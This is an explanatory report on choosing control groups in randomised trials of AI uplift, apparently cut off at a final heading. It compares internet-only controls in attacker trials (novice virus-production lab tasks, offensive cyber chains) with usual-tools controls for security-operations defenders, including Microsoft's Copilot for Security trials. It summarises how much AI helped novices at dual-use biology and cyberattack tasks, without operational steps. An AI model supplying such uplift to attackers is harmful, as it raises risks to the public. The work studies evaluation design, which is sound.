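# Choosing the control group in trials of AI assistance for security and biosecurity defenders

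## How uplift trials work, and why attacker trials compare AI with the internet alone

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers give the system to some participants, have the rest work without it, and compare the results. AI companies and governments use these trials to find out, among other things, whether AI would help someone carry out a cyberattack or produce a biological weapon. The same method can show how much AI helps the people who guard against those threats. But researchers need to adapt the designs they developed for attackers, and the main difficulty is deciding what resources the comparison group should have.

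### The parts of a trial

Uplift trials are randomised controlled trials, the method medicine has long used to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which works with the AI system under test, or a control arm, which works without it. People who choose to use AI tools may be more skilled or more curious than people who do not, so comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of the tools with the effect of those differences. Random assignment balances such differences across the arms, apart from chance variation, so researchers can attribute a gap in results to the AI. The glossary of *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of evidence on AI tools at work, gives the same reasoning. A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. If a company's results improve after it adopts AI, the cause may be the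 AI or a reorganisation in the same month. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers this problem under internal validity.

Researchers should also choose an outcome measure before they see any results. It might be the share of participants who finish a task, the number of correct answers, or the minutes taken. The uplift is the difference between the two arms on that measure. If 30 of 100 people finish with AI and 20 of 100 finish without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Some researchers divide instead of subtracting, which gives a risk ratio of 1.5 (the "risk" here is the chance of success).

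The terminology is less settled than the method. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments "human uplift studies" in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, for which they interviewed 16 people who run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the term "AI evaluation RCT" and documents several conflicting uses of "uplift": any increase in human performance from AI access, help to criminals in particular, or the improvement of one model over its predecessor. A workable definition of uplift is the change in people's performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison. That change can be zero or negative.

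An uplift figure depends on the control arm's score as much as on the treatment arm's, so a weaker control arm produces a larger figure from the same AI. Readers interpret the figure against a baseline, meaning the real-world level of performance or way of working they have in mind, which the control arm may not reproduce. The baseline often goes unstated. For example, AI companies set capability thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards, and many of these refer to increasing what humans can do but do not specify whether those humans already use AI.

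### A defender's ordinary hour

A defender is a person whose job is to prevent, detect or respond to cyberattacks or biological threats. Defenders include engineers who repair vulnerable software and staff who screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many cyber defenders work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts.

An analyst in a SOC works from an alert console, a screen that collects warnings from the organisation's computers and ranks them by severity. Suppose one warning is about a login to an employee's account from a country where the employee has never worked. The analyst uses a log search, which covers records of logins, network connections and file activity, to check what the account did next. If the employee turns out to be travelling, the analyst closes the alert with a short note. If the account has started to forward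 mail to an outside address, the analyst starts an automated playbook, a stored sequence of steps that might lock the account, end its open sessions and notify the incident team. Sorting alerts into those that need action and those that do not is called triage, and it can fill most of an hour. The analyst uses the open web for only a small part of this work, such as looking up a suspicious address.

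Some of this software now includes AI, and some analysts also use AI assistants. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### What the control arm gets in attacker trials

Trials that model attackers give the control group far fewer tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, describes the usual design of uplift studies in safety testing, in which the treatment arm has AI tools and the control arm has basic internet access and no AI. This internet-only control also has no specialist tools beyond those the task supplies. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used this kind of control in a pilot study of laboratory skills, *Measuring skill-based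 uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. The staff who scored the samples did not know which arm each came from.

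Hong and colleagues carefully defined "the internet". Control participants could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. Firewalls blocked AI companies' sites and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging, so nobody outside could coach them. The AI arm had the same web access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

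The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are about as compatible with AI greatly reducing success as with AI doubling it. With nine successes in all, the trial could hardly have settled whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

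The partial results, by contrast, favor the AI arm. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the internet arm, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That comparison deserves a little less weight because it excludes people who stopped attending regularly after random assignment. A larger share of the AI arm also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, which they ran after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It therefore seems likely that mid-2025 models help novices modestly, and unlikely that they help a great deal.

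Participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A person with a browser can already get good instruction without AI, and an internet-only control accounts for that.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based tasks, used much the same control and found far larger gains. It gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight task sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. With AI, the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about four times as high, while accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working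 with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Only one task set showed no gain, with the control arm scoring 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534. The researchers had given both arms the key published paper for it, and they suspect that this removed the searching that AI would have helped with. That explanation is tentative because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it suggests that measured uplift can depend heavily on what the control arm lacks.

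### Attacker trials in cybersecurity

The closest counterpart in cybersecurity is a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers enrolled 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 and gave half of them AI tools (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, each a chain of challenges. The researchers also compared novices with more technical participants.

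On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so these could show little difference in completion between the arms. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mix of basic knowledge and motivation. Refusals also held the AI arm back. Half of its members had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial thus measured help from models that sometimes refused requests, whereas Active Site had switched the safety classifiers off.

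In their published summary, Aguirre and colleagues describe the control groups in this trial only as having no AI access. Those groups could have had just a browser or a full set of security tools, and this affects how to interpret the 5-point gain for technical participants. The gain may be small because skilled people need AI less, or because they already had good software and the AI duplicated part of it.

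*Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang for attackers who rely on other people's code, is more explicit on this point. Its human trial had an internet-only baseline and involved 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Participants with code assistance got 0.88 of a step further on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight scenarios.

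All these figures are for models from 2025, and the technology has improved a lot since then. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that runs commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with minimal human oversight. In December 2026 the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The 18 points and the 5 points are therefore poor guides to what attackers can do now, though the reasoning behind the control arms is less out of date.

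### Why the internet alone suits a lone novice

An attacker trial is meant to show what a person with bad intentions and little training could do with AI that the same person could not do otherwise. The control group should therefore have only the resources such a person would already have. A lone beginner has a browser, videos and forum posts, but no trained colleagues, employer's software or written procedures. An internet-only control reproduces that situation fairly well, and the Active Site trial's rules on forums and messaging make sense as a way of keeping the novice alone. The control group's score is also useful in itself. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that experts had disagreed about what novices could achieve in a laboratory at all, and that the trial helped to establish a baseline.

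Choosing the control group for an attacker trial still takes some judgement, because search engines now build AI into their results and AI writes a growing share of web pages. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic has allowed its control participants "2023 level online resources" to keep out the influence of AI. Real novices no longer use a web like that. The restriction is reasonable if the aim is to measure everything AI adds, but less so if the aim is to measure what one new model adds to the AI that people already have. Motivation is also hard to match, because a determined attacker may persist for longer than a student on an hourly wage, so Active Site added a bonus for completion.

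These are adjustments to a comparison that basically fits, but it fits less well the more professional the person is. The same METR post describes the trial as a direct test of a single threat, a novice doing lab work, and calls for new designs to study teams of experts. Zhang and colleagues also collected scores from experts for comparison, and let them consult anything they found helpful except AI and their colleagues. A ban on consulting colleagues changes little for a beginner working alone, but it removes part of how an expert normally works.

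The mismatch is greater for defenders. A SOC analyst without AI still has the alert console, log search, playbooks, colleagues and years of practice working with all of them. A trial that gave the control group only a browser would remove most of the analyst's usual tools along with the AI. If the treatment group then received an assistant that could search the logs, it would do far better than the control group, which could not search them at all. The measured uplift would be large and correct for that comparison, but a security team that has had log search for years would still not know whether the assistant was worth adding.

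## Choosing what the assistant is compared with

To help that security team decide, researchers would have to compare the assistant with the way the team already works. A government worried about lone novices, a small hospital with no security staff and a SOC that already pays for an AI assistant each need a different comparison because their starting points differ. A two-arm trial can reproduce only one of those starting points.

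### The quantity that a trial estimates

An uplift trial compares two sets of resources. Call them *a* and *b*. For example, *a* might be a SOC's usual tools plus a new assistant, and *b* the usual tools alone. Write Y(*a*) for the score that a person would get with the first set, and Y(*b*) for the score that the same person would get with the second. The uplift of *a* over *b* is the difference between the averages:

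Uplift(*a*, *b*) = average of Y(*a*) − average of Y(*b*)

Nobody can observe both scores for one person on one task, because an analyst who has solved a case with AI cannot then solve it afresh without it. Random assignment gets around this by using the treatment arm's average to estimate the first term and the control arm's average to estimate the second. Statisticians call the difference an average treatment effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" on the ground that "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The difference in the formula can also be zero or negative.

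The formula has no term for the assistant alone. If *a* and *b* differ only in the assistant, the result is what the assistant contributes to that particular set of resources. If they differ in other ways as well, the result mixes several contributions, which add up along a chain:

Uplift(*a*, *c*) = Uplift(*a*, *b*) + Uplift(*b*, *c*)

Suppose a trial gives one group only a browser and the other the usual tools plus the assistant. The difference in their results then combines the value of the usual tools over a browser with the value of adding the assistant to those tools, and the trial cannot separate the two.

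Researchers who model risk often use a ratio instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the number of attackers. Ratios are convenient in models that multiply quantities together, but they don't show the starting level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Reporting each arm's score is safest, because readers can calculate either figure from the scores.

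### Four kinds of control arm

A defender trial can use the internet-only control familiar from attacker trials. Another option is a usual-tools control, which gives participants the software, data and procedures that defenders normally use, but not the assistant under test.

Researchers can also let defenders in the control arm keep whatever AI they already use. The trial then measures incremental uplift, the gain from adding a new assistant to work that already includes some AI.

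A less familiar option is to give the control arm its usual tools plus an improvement that involves no AI but takes as much money or staff time as the assistant, such as a training course, better alert rules or an extra analyst for part of the week. Trials of psychological support have a similar design, called an "attention control". *Methodological limitations of psychosocial interventions in patients with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD)*, a review of 12 trials in people with an implanted heart device, found that eight used usual care as the comparison. The reviewers point out that patients in the treatment arm also received extra attention, which may help by itself. They would probably prefer an attention control, which allows for that extra attention. A security team could likewise have benefited from spending the assistant's money and hours on something else.

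### One assistant, several answers

In this invented example, analysts investigate simulated alerts and are scored out of 100 for reaching the right conclusions. They average 35 with the internet alone and 65 with the internet plus a new assistant. With their usual tools they average 70, which rises to 78 when an older assistant is added and to 82 when the new one is added instead. A training course that costs the same as the new assistant would raise their average with the usual tools alone from 70 to 80.

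| Treatment arm | Control arm | Uplift | Decision for which the figure is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tools + new assistant | Internet only | 47 | Whether to set up a whole toolkit, assistant included, from nothing |
| Internet + new assistant | Internet only | 30 | Whether a model gives a lone novice dangerous help, or whether an organisation without security tools should use it |
| Usual tools + new assistant | Usual tools | 12 | Whether a team without AI should adopt its first assistant |
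| Usual tools + new assistant | Usual tools + older assistant | 4 | Whether a team should replace the assistant it has |
| Usual tools + new assistant | Usual tools + training course | 2 | Whether to spend the budget on the assistant or on training |

All five figures are correct, and the new assistant is the same in each. The 47-point figure is the easiest to misread. Of those points, 35 come from the tools (70 − 35) and 12 from the assistant (82 − 70), so about three quarters of the apparent gain comes from software that the researchers took away from one arm. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that analysts with its product scored 47 points more than analysts without it.

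The 12-point and 4-point estimates are both fair for professionals, and the choice between them matters to governments as well as buyers. If a regulator delays the release of a new model, defenders who have no AI lose 12 points during the delay, while those who can keep using the older assistant lose only 4.

The comparison with training can be negative even when the assistant works. If the course brought analysts to 85 instead of 80, the assistant's uplift over training would be −3, and the team would do better to buy the course. This comparison is harder to set up than the others because someone has to choose the alternative, and a weak one would inflate the assistant's uplift.

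### When tools and AI overlap, and when they depend on each other

In the example, the assistant adds 30 points for people who have only a browser and 12 for people who have their usual tools. Economists would call the tools and the assistant substitutes, because they do some of the same work. For instance, an assistant that explains unfamiliar warnings helps an analyst less if the alert console already explains them. The difference between the two gains, 12 − 30 = −18 points, measures how much the tools and the assistant overlap.

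The reverse also happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a different assistant works by reading an organisation's logs and linking events across them. It raises the score of people with only the internet from 35 to 40, since it has no logs to read, and that of people with their usual tools from 70 to 90. The tools and the assistant are complements, because each helps more when the other is present. The gain is 5 points if researchers remove the tools from both arms and 20 if they equip both, so the difference is +15. A SOC that relied on the trial without tools would reject an assistant that would raise its score by 20 points. If the researchers removed the tools from only the control arm, they would report a gain of 55 points.

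Removing the tools from both arms is therefore fair to the assistant in that nothing else differs between them, but it can overstate or understate the gain for a working defender, and the result alone doesn't show which. Knowing how the assistant works helps somewhat. An assistant that mainly supplies general knowledge is likely to overlap with existing tools, while one that acts on local data is likely to need them, though many products do both.

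Some of the apparent overlap between the tools and the assistant comes only from the scale. In the first example, unequipped analysts score 35 and have 65 points left to gain, while equipped analysts score 70 and have 30 left. The assistant adds 30 points for the unequipped analysts (46% of what was left) and 12 for the equipped ones (40%). Measured by the share of mistakes removed, it looks almost as useful to equipped analysts as to unequipped ones. Both measures are valid. A SOC that cares about the number of missed intrusions should look at the points, and a researcher who wants to know whether the tools and the assistant do the same work should look at both.

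### Placebo and standard of care

Medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades. They can compare a new drug with a placebo, an inactive lookalike, or with the standard of care, the treatment patients would otherwise receive. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which drug regulators developed internationally, explains that a placebo-controlled trial measures a drug's total effect, while a trial with an active control measures its effect relative to another working drug. When a good treatment already exists, patients usually need to know the relative effect.

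Many trials combine the two approaches. In what the guidance calls an add-on study, every patient receives standard treatment, and researchers randomly add either the new drug or a placebo. This is the medical equivalent of the 12-point comparison, in which both arms have the usual tools. Substitutes are a problem here too. The FDA generally expects add-on studies to succeed only when the new drug and the standard one work through different mechanisms. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024), in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, warn that if usual care and the new treatment share active ingredients, the trial may mask or shrink the new treatment's effect.

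The quality of the comparison treatment matters as much as its type. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, gives the example of a drug trial whose control arm receives too low a dose of an existing drug, so the trial will overestimate how much better the new drug is in practice. A defender trial would have the same flaw if its control arm could search only a few days of logs.

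The analogy with medical trials is imperfect. A placebo keeps patients from knowing which arm they are in, but people with only a browser know they have no AI, so an internet-only control is closer to what the FDA calls a no-treatment control. The ethical reasoning also carries over only in part. Doctors generally may not withhold a treatment that prevents death or lasting harm, but taking log search away from an analyst in a simulated exercise hurts nobody. In simulated trials, the reason to let the control group keep its usual tools is that this makes the result more relevant to working defenders. In trials on live alerts, the ethical reason would also apply, because an organisation could suffer a real breach.

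Medical trials also offer ways to avoid choosing a single comparison. A three-arm trial can include a placebo, an existing drug and the new drug, so that researchers learn both the new drug's total effect and its effect relative to the existing one. A factorial trial tests two treatments separately and together. The FDA cites one that found independent, additive benefits from aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in preventing deaths after heart attacks. The equivalent for defenders would have four arms: internet alone, internet plus assistant, usual tools, and usual tools plus assistant. It would show whether the benefits of the tools and the assistant overlap, but it would need many more participants. Borrowing a control arm from another trial is not a reliable way to reduce that number because, as the FDA warns, conditions may differ too much between studies.

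### What researchers do, and what the guidelines require

Researchers who run AI trials have no settled practice for control arms. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the interview study introduced above, gives the fullest account. Its 16 interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six studies were mainly about biology or biological risk, and seven dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse by attackers.

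The practitioners described very different control arms. Some restricted participants to basic internet search or to tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software. Choosing a control is difficult partly because language models rarely replace a single older tool. Instead, people add them to a collection of software that is itself changing. One interviewee gave the example of research on Copilot, an AI system that suggests code to programmers. Programmers already had editors that completed words and commands, so any measured benefit of Copilot is relative to those editors.

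Paskov and colleagues also distinguish the control condition inside a study from the baseline, which readers use to judge the size of an effect or to compare it across studies and over time. In the invented example, a trial's internet-only control might score 35, while a SOC manager reading the results has a baseline of 70, or 78 if the team already uses the older assistant. The trial is sound, and the manager makes a mistake only if they treat 35 as their own team's score.

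The interviewees would like clearer conventions, and suggest that researchers describe the technology or workflow that the AI displaces and tie both the control and the baseline to the decision or threshold that the result will inform. Where feasible, they would also like standard bundles for common settings, such as academic research and professional services. A standard bundle for SOCs would make trials easier to compare, but someone would have to update it as the software changed. The interviewees were a small group, mostly in the United States and with only one from an AI company, and nobody has yet shown that these conventions work.

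*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets requirements that address similar concerns. Researchers should make the arms identical except for access to AI. They should specify and justify the control condition, which can be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. A placebo interface has the same layout as the treatment arm's interface, with the AI features disabled. Both arms should have the same access to information. The guidelines list a "non-equivalent control condition" among the threats to a trial, such as when the treatment arm gets AI plus a structured workflow while the control arm gets no additional resources.

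The guidelines also require a paper's title to name the comparison, and their template for stating results includes the words "compared with" and a slot for the alternative. Using this template, the invented trial would report roughly that, among SOC analysts investigating simulated alerts, assignment to the new assistant raised scores by an estimated 12 points over one day, compared with usual tools and no assistant. A full statement would add a confidence interval and a warning about applying the result to other settings. If more trials reported their results this way, readers could much more easily tell which comparison a figure such as 47 or 12 came from.

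These rules exclude the 47-point comparison, which takes tools away from one arm only. But they allow the 30-point, 12-point and 4-point comparisons, because the arms in each differ only in their AI. A trial can meet that condition and still produce a figure that is of no use to a SOC. The requirement to justify the control guards against this, but the justification is worth little unless it refers to somebody's decision. The guidelines are also new, and no one has yet tested whether trials that follow them turn out better.

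### Should attackers and defenders face the same control?

The choice becomes contentious when people want to know which side AI helps more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as uncertain, because an ability to find software flaws quickly serves both the attacker who exploits them and the defender who repairs them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines each step of attack and each step of defence with similar methods in order to predict who will benefit more. It is natural to want trials that support the same comparison, and this leads to an argument for identical control arms:

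1. Developers and governments need to know whether a new AI system helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
2. To find out, they have to compare the uplift for attackers with the uplift for defenders.
3. An uplift figure depends on the control arm as well as on the AI.
4. If the two control arms have different resources, a gap between the two figures may come from those resources and not from the AI.
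5. Both control arms should therefore have the same resources. Attacker trials usually provide the internet alone, so defender trials should too.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, except that the second tacitly assumes the two figures are on a common scale. The best evidence on that assumption comes from *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents working without people tried to attack and repair the same flaws. The AI system, the software and the information supplied were the same for both tasks. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five software environments and lower in three, and none of the flaws had public solutions. In the environment where the gap was largest, agents averaged 0.603 for attack and 0.083 for repair on a scale from 0 to 1.

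Few human trials could match conditions this closely, yet Heldt and colleagues call the result only a "score contrast", because success means something different in each role. A 10-point gain in attack is therefore not the same amount of help as a 10-point gain in repair. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender has to stop the exploit without breaking the software and may still have missed another way in. In 92 of 524 overlapping test intervals where the first exploit had failed, another exploit succeeded.

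Their results on 209 publicly disclosed flaws show how misleading the gap can be. An agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and one running GPT-5.3-Codex at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The second agent repaired three fewer flaws, and its balance is more favourable to defenders only because it was worse at attacking. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which pitted AI agents against each other in a security contest, also found that the definition of success matters. Attack and defence did not differ significantly when defenders had to keep their services available, which they managed 23.9% of the time, or to prevent every intrusion, which they managed 15.2% of the time.

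The fifth step has a separate weakness. It treats "the same control" as the same list of resources, when it could equally mean the same rule for choosing resources. The rule might be to give each control group whatever its members would have without the new assistant. That rule leads to a different argument:

1. People use uplift figures to predict what will change if attackers or defenders gain access to an assistant.
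2. For each group, the change starts from what the group has now.
3. Novice attackers and professional defenders have different resources now.
4. Their control arms should therefore have different resources.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that a study derive its definition of uplift from an explicit model of the risk.

Supporters of identical arms could reasonably object that this gives researchers too much freedom. Researchers could inflate the defensive benefit by describing the typical defender as poorly equipped, or shrink it by doing the opposite. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that even an internet-only arm leaves many choices open. Researchers can address the problem by publishing and justifying the contents of the control arm before the trial starts. Limiting every control arm to a browser would remove the freedom to choose how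 defenders are described, but the resulting description would be plainly wrong for most professionals.

Defenders also vary more than the second argument implies. A bank may have a security operations center, while a small charity may have a part-time technician and a search engine. For the charity, an internet-only control is the status quo, so the 30-point figure is the relevant one. The argument still holds, but researchers have to say which defenders they mean and should not assume that all of them have good tools.

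The most serious objection to using the status quo as the control is that it changes. *Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?* points out that in medicine, a treatment that beats usual care becomes the control in the next trial. If AI trials work the same way, each new model will be compared only with the last. If five successive models each add 4 points, every trial will report a small gain, even though the total gain is 20 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this kind of unnoticed increase in risk to a boiling frog, and notes that AI developers have no shared baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which the added risk of a release is likely to be low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. *Toward Risk Thresholds for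 AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that measuring risk this way can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

This objection applies more strongly to trials of attackers than to trials of defenders. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with others already available can be useful for judging a single release, but calls the approach a slippery slope if developers rely on it for release after release of models that anyone can download. Misuse trials therefore have good reason to keep a control arm without AI, even though real attackers now have AI. A SOC choosing between two products doesn't have that reason, and it needs the 4-point comparison. However, a team that rejected five upgrades in a row because each added only 4 points would end up 20 points behind.

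On balance, the argument for separate control arms is stronger when a trial is meant to inform a decision about real attackers or defenders. Identical arms are useful for testing the model itself, such as whether it gives better general advice on breaking into systems or on protecting them. Even then, an assistant that depends on local data would look worse than it is. Other features are worth matching across attacker and defender trials, including the model version, the time allowed and the payment for good work. The safeguards may have to differ, because some developers give vetted security organisations access that the public does not have.

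Separate control arms do not show which side gains more overall, even if one uplift figure is subtracted from the other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on what happens when both sides invest more in cybersecurity. Further investment tends to help the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but it tends to help the defender when investment is high. If AI acts like extra investment, the same pair of assistants, one for each side, could make a poorly protected organisation less safe and a well protected one safer. To compare the two sides, analysts would need to know how well each performs without the assistant, and a usual-tools control arm measures this for defenders.

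## Giving the control group the defenders' usual tools

The 12-point comparison in the invented example needs a control group that works the way a SOC already does. Researchers rarely have a whole SOC to experiment on, so they usually recruit outsiders, build an environment and choose its tools. Companies that sell AI assistants ran or paid for the main trials of this kind. The control participants in those trials all had professional consoles but lacked much of what a working team has.

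### What the usual tools are

Researchers who plan a usual-tools control have to specify whose usual tools they mean, because a bank has far more extensive tools than a school. If *u* is the chosen group's resources, the control arm gets *u*, the treatment arm gets *u* plus the assistant, and the trial estimates Uplift(*u* + assistant, *u*). If the defenders already use an AI assistant, researchers also have to decide whether to include it in *u*. If they do, the trial measures incremental uplift.

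How the tools are set up also matters. A log search helps little if the participant lacks permission to see email records, and a playbook does nothing until someone connects it to the systems it is meant to act on.

Leaving a tool out of both arms can raise the measured gain from the assistant if the tool is a substitute for it, or lower the gain if the two complement each other.

| Resource | What defenders use it for | Likely change in the measured gain if both arms lack it |
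|---|---|---|
| Alert console | Ranking warnings and grouping related ones into one incident | Larger, because an assistant that summarises incidents also does the grouping |
| Log search | Checking what an account or computer did around the time of an alert | Larger if the assistant fetches logs itself, smaller if it can only interpret what the analyst finds |
| Detection rules | Raising alerts and suppressing known false alarms | Larger, because the assistant gets credit for dismissing alerts that well-tuned rules would not raise |
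| Automated playbooks | Collecting routine facts, locking accounts | Larger, especially for time |
| Threat databases | Checking addresses and files against known attacks | Larger if the assistant has the same knowledge built in |
| Internal documentation | Finding out which systems matter and who may do what | Smaller if the assistant would have read it |
| Scripts | Decoding or filtering data with small programs the analyst has written | Larger, because many assistants can write such programs on request |
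| Colleagues | Second opinions, memory of earlier incidents | Larger for junior staff, but smaller if colleagues would have caught the assistant's mistakes |

These directions are educated guesses. The published trials compared whole sets of tools and did not vary them one at a time.

Giving the control group its usual tools can considerably change the measured benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigation takes 60 minutes by hand: 20 to collect routine facts, 25 to judge them and 15 to write the report. An assistant cuts the collecting to 2 minutes and the writing to 5, so the analyst finishes in 32 minutes and saves 47%. But a playbook would also cut the collecting to 2 minutes, so a control group that has one would finish in 42 minutes. Compared with that group, the assistant saves 24%.

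### Microsoft's trials of Copilot for Security

Copilot for Security is an AI assistant that Microsoft builds into its security products. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested it on 147 security professionals in December 2023 and January 2024. The participants came from a staffing agency that serves large companies, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience. Everyone worked in Defender XDR, Microsoft's console for investigating attacks, in an environment the researchers created for the experiment. A randomly chosen half also had Copilot.

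The environment contained traces of two simulated attacks, one using ransomware and one using a hijacked inbox for financial fraud. Participants wrote a summary of an incident, then answered multiple-choice questions about what the attackers' scripts did, the facts of the incident and the right response. Each task was worth up to five points.

Professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions with Copilot and 9.07 without it, a gain of 7% (P = 0.04). Nearly all of the gain came from script analysis. Copilot made practically no difference to accuracy on the incident report, where the Copilot group scored 3.13 and the control group 3.15, or on the response task, where they scored 2.97 and 2.95.

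The written summaries differed much more. Copilot users included 6.95 of 15 key facts on average, against 4.67 for the control group, a gain of 49%. But Copilot users could paste in the summary Copilot had written, so this figure partly measures Copilot's own output. The researchers had a language model grade the summaries and did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could earn full marks for its facts and still contain errors.

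### Adjusting time for accuracy

Edelman and colleagues also report that professionals with Copilot finished 22% faster overall. That isn't a simple difference in average times. A participant who guesses finishes early, so comparing raw times would reward the less accurate group. The researchers instead estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, give the formula for this method:

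1. Using only the control participants, fit a straight line that predicts a person's time *T* from their accuracy *A*: *T* = α + β*A*. The slope β is the number of extra minutes that go with one extra point.
2. Put the Copilot group's average accuracy into the line. The result is the predicted time for a control group of equal accuracy.
3. Subtract the Copilot group's actual average time from the predicted time.

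To judge how certain the answer is, the researchers repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the control participants, a technique called bootstrapping.

Suppose the control group averages 9 points in 60 minutes, the Copilot group averages 10 points in 50 minutes, and β is 4. The raw saving is 10 minutes, or 17%. The line predicts that a control group scoring 10 would take 64 minutes, so the adjusted saving is 14 minutes, or 22%. Because a fitted line of this kind always passes through the group's averages, the method reduces to a short sum:

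Adjusted saving = raw saving + β × (gap in accuracy)

The adjustment therefore depends on β, which describes differences between people rather than what would happen if the same person took more time. A skilled analyst may be both quick and accurate, which lowers β and can make it negative. Bono and Xu found this with some of their multiple-choice questions. Control participants who knew the answer gave it quickly, and those who didn't gained little by spending longer. The adjustment then counted against Copilot, whose users came out 25% slower on those questions despite scoring slightly higher. When Bono and Xu dropped the first question, on which Copilot users still seemed to be learning the tool, the gap shrank to 11% and was no longer statistically significant.

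As Bono and Xu describe their bootstrap, it resamples only the control participants, which leaves out chance variation in the Copilot group and probably makes the savings look more certain than they are.

For the professionals in the Copilot for Security trial, the accuracy gap was small, so the adjustment probably matters less than the choice of tasks. In the table of adjusted times, Copilot users took 46.2% less time on the incident summary, 20.5% less on the incident report and a statistically uncertain 10.1% less on script analysis. They were 26.3% slower on the response task. Edelman and colleagues suggest that this was because the task was very short and Copilot often took over 20 seconds to open. The overall saving is 23.1% in the table and 22% in the text. Microsoft's customer leaflet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, presents the other results but omits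 the slowdown.

### The novice sample

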